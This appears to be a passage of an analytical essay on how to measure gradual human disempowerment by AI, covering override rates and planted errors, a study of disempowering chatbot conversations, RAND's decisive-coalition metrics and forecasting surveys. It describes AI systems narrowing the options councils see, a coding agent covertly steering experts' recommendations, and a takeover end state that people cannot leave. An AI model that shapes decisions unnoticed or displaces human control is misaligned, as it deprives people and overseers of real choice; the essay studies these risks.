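| AI share of GDP | Power outside markets, such as an army's | The price of AI |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | AI's influence over the options that a board considers | How a company divides up its decisions |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Payments that people approve without reading | Repeated trading of the same assets |
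| Complexity of legislation | Simple laws that hand over wide powers | Exceptions that voters asked for |

National accounts split income between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues want to add AI's share as a third category. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on claims assessors, then replaces them with a program that costs $500,000 a year. If statisticians value the program at its price, its measured contribution is a twentieth of the assessors', although it now decides every claim. If the price then halves, AI's share of GDP falls, although the program still decides every claim in the same way.

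Labour's share of GDP has a usefully long record. It has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, including the 1960s, when federal law gave Black citizens in the South effective access to the ballot. Because it hardly moved during such a large change in who governed, it is probably a poor measure of collective control, though it may still reflect workers' bargaining power. Wages could be misleading, because Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which they rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Wage data would therefore look reassuring at first.

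Suppose two companies each make 20 major decisions a year. In the first, an AI system draws up every shortlist and the board always picks the first option, so the official share of decisions made by AI is zero. In the second, an AI system makes 15 of the decisions alone, a share of 75 per cent, but the board can reverse any of them the next morning. The second board may well have more control.

Unsupervised spending is a useful measure because auditors can trace payments. But a trading program that buys and sells the same $1 million of shares 1,000 times in a year has spent $1 billion, though it never had more than $1 million at risk. A better measure would be how much money a system could lose before a person could stop it.

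Legal complexity is meant to show whether people can understand their laws. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, often because voters and lobbyists wanted exemptions, and a one-sentence act telling officials to follow an AI system's decisions on welfare would score as simple. Researchers could instead give legislators a short quiz on the bills they had just passed, to be taken without AI help.

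Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. That is close to collective control itself, so it would need its own indicator.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems lack external reference points. A thermometer can be calibrated against the freezing and boiling points of water, but nobody knows whether people would have lost control when AI accounted for 10 per cent of GDP or 70 per cent. The paper also leaves open where the tipping points are and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

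Their argument suggests another indicator, which is how much of an institution's work would stop if people stopped cooperating. It has at least one natural reference point, zero, where people have no leverage. If a dockers' strike halted 90 per cent of a port's cargo in 2026 and only 30 per cent in 2030, the dockers would have lost most of their leverage. For a government, the equivalent might be the share of its revenue that comes from taxing wages and household spending. Such figures measure people's leverage but not their control, since Norway's government has large oil revenues and still answers to its voters.

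### Why adoption isn't disempowerment

Several of these metrics measure how much people use AI. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such proposals often fail to separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone writes software with AI, they may simply be getting more done.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and later 75 per cent. If the share of new code written by people measured their control over Google's software, they would have lost two-thirds of that control. But human developers still review the AI-generated code and presumably want it.

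In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The second figure is more useful because it covers what people do as well as what AI does. But "steer or contribute" could describe both an engineer who decides what a program is for and one who corrects a variable name. The remaining 12 per cent might be routine updates that nobody wants to read. A fall from 88 to 50 per cent could mean that engineers had lost control of the code, or that they had stopped checking things that never go wrong.

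The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. His account makes the engineers' role more important to track, but it doesn't show who sets the aims. Figures on code also don't measure the public's control over Google, because engineers could steer every change to a product that voters and regulators had no power to influence.

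Adoption is still worth measuring because low adoption rules out one kind of loss. A ministry that uses no AI, for example, hasn't lost control of its decisions to an AI system. High adoption only shows where to look more closely. The blog post recommends combining adoption figures with interviews of people who use AI in the sector.

### Testing the people who approve

One way to look more closely is to record how often people overrule an AI system. The override rate depends on the quality of the system as well as on the people reviewing it. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of good ones that they reject by mistake, the override rate is

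*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose one office has a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. A second office has a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its reviewers catch only 18 per cent. If both sets of reviewers wrongly reject 2 per cent of good recommendations, both offices have an override rate of about 3.6 per cent. Yet the first office has good software and alert staff, while the second lets through more than four-fifths of its system's errors.

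*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends planting known errors, which would also show whether the bank's clerk reads the overnight list. If 100 errors were planted in each office, the first set of reviewers would catch about 80 and the second about 18, a difference the override rates couldn't reveal. The auditor should also check how many sound recommendations the reviewers reject, because someone who rejected 80 per cent of all recommendations without reading them would catch about 80 per cent of the planted errors too.

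A comment below the post points out that such tests concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to stage. This gets worse as AI improves, because an auditor can't plant an error that only the system is clever enough to recognise. The comment adds that oversight can fail even after a reviewer has spotted a problem, for instance if managers fear legal liability or respond too slowly. A better test would track whether anyone stopped each planted error. If reviewers caught 80 out of 100 but managers acted in time on only a quarter of those, the organisation would have stopped 20.

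The post also suggests testing how well people can predict a system's behaviour. Someone with a remote control for the universe who doesn't know what the buttons do isn't very powerful. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind has more control than one who types prompts and picks the best result. To run this test in a ministry, researchers could describe 50 cases to officials, ask them what the system would recommend, then change one fact in each case and ask again.

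However, predicting something is different from controlling it. People can predict the sunrise but can't change it. A chess player who uses a strong program can't predict its moves, but she can expect it to win and can switch it off. Officials should probably be able to predict a system's aims and limits, and what would make it change its advice, even if they can't predict every answer. A high score on these predictions would be useful evidence of control only if the officials could also act on what they predicted.

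### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest measurement of disempowerment so far concerns individual users. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the two papers measure very different things.

Situational disempowerment can affect a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might ask it to write her public comment because she is short of time, and the comment might fail to express her view.

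Transcripts rarely show what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

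One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
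| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Even low rates can involve many people. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures in the last column of the table are probably too low, because people who come to regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

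To validate the ratings, the researchers compared them with human ones. More than 95 per cent were within one level of the human rating, and the first filter kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that mattered. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. That program would score 75 per cent on a test set with equal numbers at each level, and over 95 per cent if fewer than one case in twenty was severe.

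Small error rates can also distort counts of rare categories. About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076 per cent, were rated as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If the process wrongly gave that rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of them, or two-thirds, would be errors. The researchers caution against treating their figures as precise.

They also rated four "amplifying factors", including emotional attachment to the AI and the user's vulnerability, and found that disempowerment was generally more common where these were stronger, as their account predicts. But the same model rated both the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript, and Campbell and Fiske showed that a shared method can easily produce a correlation. Interviews with the users would be much better convergent evidence.

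### Trends and thumbs

To study trends, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released new models at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase was too gradual for a release alone to explain it.

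The researchers also say that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed as the models improved. Suppose users rate 2,000 conversations in a month, 100 of which are worrying. If 750 of those ratings were complaints about broken code, and better models make them unnecessary, the worrying share rises from 5 to 8 per cent while the number of worrying conversations stays at 100.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because those signs often included regret. A low rating can therefore be evidence of disempowerment that the user has noticed, but a high rating is only weak evidence against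 disempowerment, because users can't penalize an assistant for a falsehood they still believe.

AI companies often train assistants on people's preferences, so the researchers also tested whether such training rewards disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce such answers and used a standard preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, to choose among up to 32 replies to each prompt. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

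### From individual users to collective control

*Who's in Charge?* deliberately excludes how much power a person has from its definition of situational disempowerment. It says that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values. It also accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

Individual distortions could still affect collective control if they all pushed the same way. A referendum that would have passed by 51 to 49 would fail if a popular assistant's slightly slanted summary of the proposal moved 2 per cent of voters from yes to no. A classifier might rate each of those conversations as mild or harmless. By contrast, thousands of severe cases in which people wrongly concluded that a former partner was a narcissist would do great harm to those involved but have almost no effect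 on how society is governed.

Researchers would need to compare answers across users to detect the first kind of case, which they can't do by rating single conversations. They could ask an assistant the same political question in thousands of ordinary phrasings and measure which way its answers leaned. They could then check whether its users' opinions moved in that direction more than other people's.

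Satisfaction is even weaker evidence about collective control than about individual control. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, citizens have safer streets and better services, so surveys would probably find them content. Surveys in a well-run democracy would find the same, so satisfaction can't distinguish the two situations, although a sudden rise in discontent might show that people wanted something they couldn't get.

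### An index of power between groups

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose measuring power at the level of groups instead. They take V-Dem as one of their models and begin with universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they describe power as a relation in which one actor's wishes affect what another does. The power of a technology company over a university, for example, would have six dimensions:

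- the *bases* of its power, such as money, data and computers;
- the *means* by which it uses them, such as funding research or hiring professors;
- the *scope*, or which of the university's activities it can affect;
- the *degree*, or how much it changes the chance of a particular action, such as dropping a research topic;
- the cost to the company of exerting influence;
- the cost to the university.

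The last of these needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. These can be very different. A university might sign a restrictive contract at no expense but lose its only access to advanced models if it declined. The cost of refusing is more relevant to control, because people who would lose too much by refusing have little control.

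Assessing six dimensions for each of the twelve one-way relations between four groups would require at least 72 assessments, and more if the technology sector were divided into giants and start-ups. None of these has been scored yet. Kim and colleagues have completed a conceptual framework, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building indices. They have not yet decided on the final list of groups, the indicators, the data, how to treat missing values or how to combine the dimensions. The method of combining them can change a ranking as much as it does in democracy indices.

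They want experts from all four groups to settle these matters using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's views and answer again until the answers stabilise. Anonymity is sensible here because a campaigner might otherwise defer to an executive from a large AI company.

Such an index could be very useful for detecting a few companies or officials gaining power through AI, including the junta that holds a country with armed drones. It is less suited to detecting gradual disempowerment, because its definition covers only relations between human actors. If governments, companies and universities all came to follow AI systems equally, the balance between them might not change. Adding AI systems as a fifth group would help, but researchers would first have to decide whether an AI system has the wants or intentions that the definition requires.

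The index also measures power one pair at a time. The people who emptied the lake by fishing had no power over one another, and they lacked a way to make a binding decision together. To measure that ability, researchers would need to find out which groups can settle a decision by agreeing on it. RAND's coalition metrics use this approach.

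## Measuring who can decide an outcome

The people fishing in the lake could save its fish only if some group among them could set a quota for everyone. Social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, calls such a group a *decisive coalition*, because its members' agreement is enough to settle the outcome whatever anyone else wants. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking decisive coalitions to find out whether humans are losing the ability to shape collective outcomes.

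According to *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in The Washington Stand, a Christian advocacy group's news site, the RAND report is about humanity's capacity to make consequential choices over shared resources, institutions and the social environment. This capacity is very close to collective control, so Moon and Boudreaux are trying to measure the construct itself, and their figures can change even in a country where nobody has frozen an account or blocked a vote.

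### Decisive coalitions and the end state

On a city council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition. Any four do too, but they could spare one. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it can't spare anyone, so this council has 10 minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the *distribution* of decisive coalitions, or which groups have the ability to settle decisions;
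- the *size* of minimal coalitions, which is three on this council;
- the *composition* of minimal coalitions, or how many of their members are humans and how many are AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe three ways in which AI could change who decides. A city could take humans out of the decision, for example by replacing the council with one official and a planning program. They call this *human disenfranchisement*, a narrower use of the word than Bales's. The city could also give AI systems votes of their own, which they call *AI enfranchisement*. Or an AI system could shape the options that reach the council, which they call *agenda control*.

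In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every member has a veto, and nobody outside the coalition can affect the result. If the coalition has only one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining conflicting beliefs, calls that member a dictator.

Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave this state. The AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. There is also a formal reason, since a coalition that decides everything also decides whether to change the rules.

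A single minimal coalition isn't alarming by itself, though. A five-member council that requires unanimity has one, made up of every member. A parliament in which one party holds 160 of 300 seats and always follows its leader has, in practice, a minimal coalition of one person, but voters can remove that person at the next election. Before concluding that a country had reached the end state, a researcher would need to check who was in the coalition and whether "every choice" included whether to hold another election.

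### Adding AI votes to a council

The *Banzhaf index*, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf later reinvented, turns a list of coalitions into a figure for each member's power. A member is critical to a winning coalition if it would lose without her. If member *i* is critical to *η*ᵢ winning coalitions, her share of the power is

*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ ÷ Σⱼ *η*ⱼ,

where the sum covers all members.

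On the council of five, a member is critical when exactly two others vote with her, which can happen in six ways. Each of her four colleagues is also critical in six ways, so her share of the total is 6 ÷ 30, or 20 per cent. The other four can vote in 16 ways, so if each voted by coin toss, her vote would decide the result 6 times in 16, or 37.5 per cent.

Suppose the city now adds AI members with one vote each, and a motion still needs more than half of all votes.

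| Council | Votes needed | Minimal winning coalitions | All-human ones | Chance that a given human's vote decides | Humans' total share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 3 | 10 | 10 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 5 humans, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 | 31% | 71% |
| 5 humans, 5 AI systems | 6 | 210 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 humans, 5 AI copies that always vote alike | 6 | 5, counting the copies as one member | 0 | 3% | 14% |

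With five independent AI members, humans still have half the power. If they vote together, they can block any motion but can't pass one alone. The AI members can also block any motion by voting together. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) separates the power to initiate action from the power to prevent it, and also measures the power of a whole body to act. If everyone votes at random, the council of five passes half of all motions, while the council of ten passes 38 per cent.

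Coleman found that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council nearly immobilised it, and that enlarging the Council weakened it further. At first, a decision needed seven of 11 votes, including those of all five permanent members. Ignoring abstentions, 57 of the 2,048 combinations of yes and no votes meet that rule, or 2.8 per cent. Since the enlargement, a decision has needed nine of 15 votes, still including all five permanent members, and 2.6 per cent of combinations meet the rule. Coleman also linked a weak power to act with the difficulty of restraining public nuisances such as water pollution, which resembles the problem at the lake. People could lose collective control in this way as AI systems gained vetoes, even if no outcome ever favoured those systems. A monitor that tracked only the balance between human and AI votes would miss that loss.

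The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is a bad assumption if the AI members are copies of one model. Suppose a committee has five humans and five copies that always vote alike, and a motion needs six votes to pass. The copies need only one human to join them. The humans also need one AI vote, but they can get it only by winning over all five copies. A given human's vote therefore decides the outcome only once in 32 times.

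AI votes can also leave human power intact. Suppose each human tells a different AI member how to vote. Any three humans then control six votes, so there are again 10 decisive groups of three humans, although the membership hasn't changed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to design this kind of control. It models a deployed AI system as a *social choice function*, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision, and judges it by formal criteria. In the voting example, the composition metric would give a false alarm if researchers recorded only that a machine had cast the vote, so they also need to find out whose preferences the vote followed.

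### Controlling the result without a vote

Suppose the council is deciding how to use an empty site, and all five members would most like a park. An AI system prepares the shortlist, which contains only a car park and a warehouse. The council chooses the car park by five votes to none. There are still 10 minimal coalitions, all consisting of humans, and humans still have 100 per cent of the Banzhaf power.

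Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options the system has excluded. Whether the RAND metrics detect it depends on which options researchers include when they work out who is decisive. If they include only the shortlist, any three humans can still settle the choice, so the metrics don't change. If they include the park, even all five humans can't get it unless the AI system shortlists it, so each of the 10 minimal coalitions for the park consists of three humans and the system. The number of all-human minimal coalitions has fallen from 10 to zero, and the system has 35 per cent of the Banzhaf power, compared with 13 per cent for each human.

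Researchers can therefore use the metrics to detect this kind of agenda control, but only if they know what is missing from the shortlist. They could ask members to write down their own options before seeing the AI system's, then compare the two lists. Boudreaux similarly sets out ideas before asking the model anything. If members can add the park to the shortlist themselves, any three of them are decisive again.

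An AI system can also control the result without excluding anything. Suppose the options are a park, a school and housing, and the council's preferences are as follows:

- two members prefer the park, then the school, then housing;
- two prefer the school, then housing, then the park;
- one prefers housing, then the park, then the school.

In majority votes between two options at a time, the park beats the school, the school beats housing, and housing beats the park. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An AI system that sets the order can therefore choose any of the three, but only because the members disagree. The coalition metrics would probably miss this power even with a complete list of options, because three members who shared a first choice would get that choice in any order.

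Advice can have a large effect too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the specialists' knowledge. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. The options the agent favoured were enough to predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

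Because both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and a persuasive human colleague might have had a similar effect. But the specialists seemed largely unaware of the agent's influence, or unwilling to mention it. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Each specialist had the only vote, so a coalition count would attribute all the power to humans.

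The experiment's method could fill this gap in the RAND metrics. Where a ministry has two acceptable options, researchers could randomly choose which one its AI system favours and record how often the ministry chooses that option. Unlike an interview, this could detect the system's influence even if officials didn't notice it.

### Which votes are blocked

The voting criterion in the administrative disempowerment question has a threshold of 5 per cent of voting-age citizens, whoever they support, so it does not distinguish blocked votes that change the result from those that don't. Suppose a million people intend to vote, and the leading candidate is ahead by 52 to 48 per cent. If a software fault blocks 50,000 of them at random, about 26,000 will be the leader's supporters and 24,000 the rival's. The lead shrinks from 40,000 votes to about 38,000, and the expected vote shares are still 52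 and 48 per cent. If the software blocks 50,000 of the leader's supporters instead, the rival wins by 480,000 votes to 470,000.

The Banzhaf index is also the same for both elections, because each has 950,000 remaining voters, all human, and any 475,001 of them form a minimal decisive coalition. Coleman warned that the power given by rules is useful for predicting behaviour but isn't enough on its own. To tell the two elections apart, a researcher needs to know what the blocked people wanted.

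A simple measure would divide the leader's net loss of votes by the original lead. This gives 5 per cent in the random case (2,000 ÷ 40,000) and 125 per cent in the targeted case (50,000 ÷ 40,000). Anything above 100 per cent reverses the result. The measure also detects cases below the question's threshold. Blocking 1 per cent of voters changes the winner of a race of 50.4 to 49.6 per cent if all of them support the leader, while blocking 5 per cent can't change the winner of a race of 60 to 40 per cent.

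Because ballots are secret, researchers would have to estimate how blocked people would have voted, for instance from surveys or earlier results in the same neighbourhoods. In West Bengal they would also have to compare the deletions with the winning margin in each constituency, since they could infer little about individual seats from a statewide total. If a state blocks every member of a small minority from voting in a safe constituency, the result stays the same, but those people have still lost their share in collective control.

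Someone who could choose which 5 per cent of votes to block could decide any two-candidate race with a lead of less than five points. An AI system with this ability would have power over the election even if it never used the ability and the count of blocked votes was zero.

### Empowerment and POWER

AI researchers have developed their own measures of power, mostly for single agents such as robots. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could transmit to what it later senses:

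*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*).

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the action, *S*′ is the state the agent senses afterwards, and *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero bits if actions do nothing, and log₂ *N* bits if the agent can reliably bring about any of *N* distinguishable states. A passenger in a lift that serves eight floors has 3 bits of empowerment, or zero if the buttons are broken.

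The formula can also measure an AI system's influence over people. If the 50 specialists were equally likely to follow their agent whichever option it favoured, its influence was

1 + 0.86 log₂ 0.86 + 0.14 log₂ 0.14 ≈ 0.42 bits

per decision, out of a possible 1. But the score would also be 1 if the specialists always did the opposite of what the agent favoured. Empowerment measures how much an action affects the result, regardless of whether anyone gets what they want.

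*POWER*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues defined in work on why AI systems might seek power, brings goals in. It is the average success that an agent could achieve across many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*] × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

For each goal, *R* scores how good a state is, and *V* is the highest total score the agent can expect from that state on. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later scores. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change the score of its current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

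Suppose a traveller will take one train and stay for good in the town where it ends, and each town's value to her is a random number between 0 and 1. At a station with *n* lines she can pick the best of *n* towns, so her POWER is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). This is 0.5 with one line and 0.75 with three.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying such measures, but its example of a remote control with unexplained buttons shows a serious problem with them. Suppose the remote has eight unlabelled buttons, each of which leads to a different future. Its owner has 3 bits of empowerment and a POWER of about 0.89, because both formulas assume she uses the buttons in the best possible way. But she doesn't know what the buttons do, so she has one chance in eight of getting the future she wants most, and on average she does no better than someone with a single button. *Goal Revelation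 as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes clear that the maximum in the empowerment formula scores a situation and doesn't describe what a person will do.

A defender could reply that empowerment covers perception as well as influence. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, describes it as a combination of the two, so effects that an agent can't sense don't count. Someone who can see what each button does could also learn by pressing them all. That works in a lift, but a country can't try eight ways of governing with AI and then return to where it started.

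People already have trouble with tools whose results they can't assess. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less so they could break the task down and check the agent's work. A measure based on what people could do with the agent would score the heavy delegators at least as highly as the experts.

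Neither formula can yet be applied to a whole society. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several agents that affect one another. Treating the people at the lake as one agent would give them high empowerment, since together they could choose almost any catch, but it would ignore that they have no means of agreeing. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) also calls empowerment "notoriously expensive to compute" even for simple artificial agents, and calculating it for a country would require a model of how people's actions change their society. Coalition counts are cruder but much easier to obtain.

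### What an agency audit would need

RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits". These would assess how organisations' use of a new model might affect human decision-making, much as developers and outside testers already check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Moon and Boudreaux want benchmarks that would detect a model displacing people from decisive coalitions, swaying the result or narrowing the options people see.

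Testers can study some of this before a model's release, such as how strongly people follow its suggestions and which options it leaves off a shortlist. But whether the model is part of a coalition depends on how an institution uses it. The same model could correct spelling in one ministry and choose which bills reach the minister in another, so an audit of who or what makes up a coalition has to take place inside the institution.

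Many different organisations hold the data. Legislatures usually publish their rules and votes, but company boards rarely do. The organisation that uses an AI system, and sometimes the supplier, has records of what the system recommended, but a record of rejected options exists only if somebody decided to keep one. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how wide a system's authority is. The last two should be fairly easy to obtain from an organisation's own records, but override rates are hard to interpret without planted errors.

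Randomised trials would provide better evidence of influence, but they are slow. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of trials that test how AI affects people's performance. The solutions they document include standard task libraries and testing systems that track versions. Agency audits would need both, because researchers can't compare two models if the participants had different tasks, and results for one version of a model may not apply to its replacement.

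Moon and Boudreaux recommend repeating the measurements over time, because each change on its own may not look catastrophic. Like a world average of democracy scores, a national figure would also need weights, since an AI vote in one nuclear command could matter more than AI votes on 500 parish councils.

They also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. A rule requiring at least one human in every decisive coalition would still allow the council with five identical AI members, where humans have 14 per cent of the power. A stricter rule could require that humans be able to pass a decision without any AI vote and put forward options of their own. Inspectors would still have to see the humans do both, because members who have relied on an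 AI system's shortlists for ten years may no longer know how to write one.

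## Testing whether the events predict later harm

A count of blocked votes leaves out most of what the coalition metrics cover, such as who draws up the options. It could still be a useful warning if such events tend to come before something worse. McCaslin and colleagues give the most detailed figures on this for the administrative disempowerment question. They asked two small groups how much a "yes" would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

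### How much an answer would change a forecast

McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by its *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief about a later outcome. Call the event *c* and the outcome *U*. Each person estimated the chance of the outcome, *p* = P(*U*), the chance of the event, P(*c*), and the chance of the outcome if the event happens, P(*U* | *c*). From these three numbers it is possible to work out P(*U* | not *c*), the chance of the outcome if the event doesn't happen. The value of information is

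VOI = P(*c*) × *D*[P(*U* | *c*)] + P(not *c*) × *D*[P(*U* | not *c*)],

where *D*[*q*] = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new belief *q* is from the old belief *p*. It is zero if the belief hasn't changed. Because the formula weights each change by its probability, an event that would transform someone's view has a low value if they are nearly sure it won't happen. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* explains that if someone's answers are consistent, the result is the mutual information between the event and the outcome.

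A question is most valuable when its answer settles the outcome. For a person who gives the outcome probability *p*, that maximum value is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is small if the person is already almost certain. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided each person's value for a question by that person's maximum. On this scale, an irrelevant question scores 0 per cent and a question whose answer would settle the outcome scores 100 per cent.

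### First place in both groups

Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts, nearly all much more worried, each answered a random selection of the questions, and five got the one on administrative disempowerment.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated the question | 8 | 5 |
| Group's average estimate of extinction risk | 0.25% | 16.8% |
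| Chance of the event by 2030 | 16% | 37% |
| Relative risk | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Share of maximum value of information | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Rank among questions for 2030 | 1st of 8 | 1st of 7 |

Relative risk is a person's estimate of extinction risk if the event happens, divided by their current estimate. The table gives the average of these ratios.

Two groups that disagree so much about extinction both ranked the question about administrative disempowerment first, but they compared it with only six or seven others. McCaslin and colleagues had written 75 questions and used quick forecasts to choose which ones to study fully. People who knew the experts' views made these forecasts on their behalf. To check the filter, the researchers also kept a randomly chosen question from the bottom half, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement. The experts ranked it second among the questions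 for 2030, so the filter may have removed several questions that they would have rated above administrative disempowerment.

It also scored highest among the 2030 questions for the experts, but those questions averaged only 0.63 per cent of the maximum, compared with 5.9 per cent for questions with later deadlines. A question about whether anyone will have built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 reached 14.7 per cent. Someone who shares the experts' views would learn far more from its answer, but would have to wait 40 years longer.

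### One superforecaster's answer

Most of the superforecasters' 3.55 per cent came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The calculation goes as follows:

1. If the event doesn't happen, the risk falls to (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) ÷ 0.995, or about 0.05 per cent.
2. If it does happen, the divergence is 0.367. Multiplied by the 0.005 chance of the event, this contributes 0.00183.
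3. The divergence if it doesn't happen is 0.00015, which contributes almost the same amount because the chance is 0.995.
4. The total is 0.00198. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1 per cent is 0.00791, so the question reaches 25 per cent of it.

This person placed half of all extinction risk from AI in the 1 in 200 futures where the event happens. The average for the other seven people is (8 × 3.55 − 25) ÷ 7, or roughly 0.5 per cent. If the averages for the other questions stayed the same, administrative disempowerment would drop from first to fifth of eight.

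Leaving out the decisive respondent changes the relative risk even more. That respondent's ratio was 100, so the average for the other seven is (8 × 13.4 − 100) ÷ 7, or about 1. Three of those seven wouldn't have changed their estimates, and one would have lowered theirs. The typical superforecaster in this group didn't regard the event as a sign that extinction was more likely.

McCaslin and colleagues disclose the outlier and argue for keeping it because one unusual opinion among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason not to delete it, but the rating depends on probabilities so small that people have little practice judging them. If the same person had said the event would raise the risk to 1 per cent instead of 10, the question would have scored only 0.9 per cent of the maximum.

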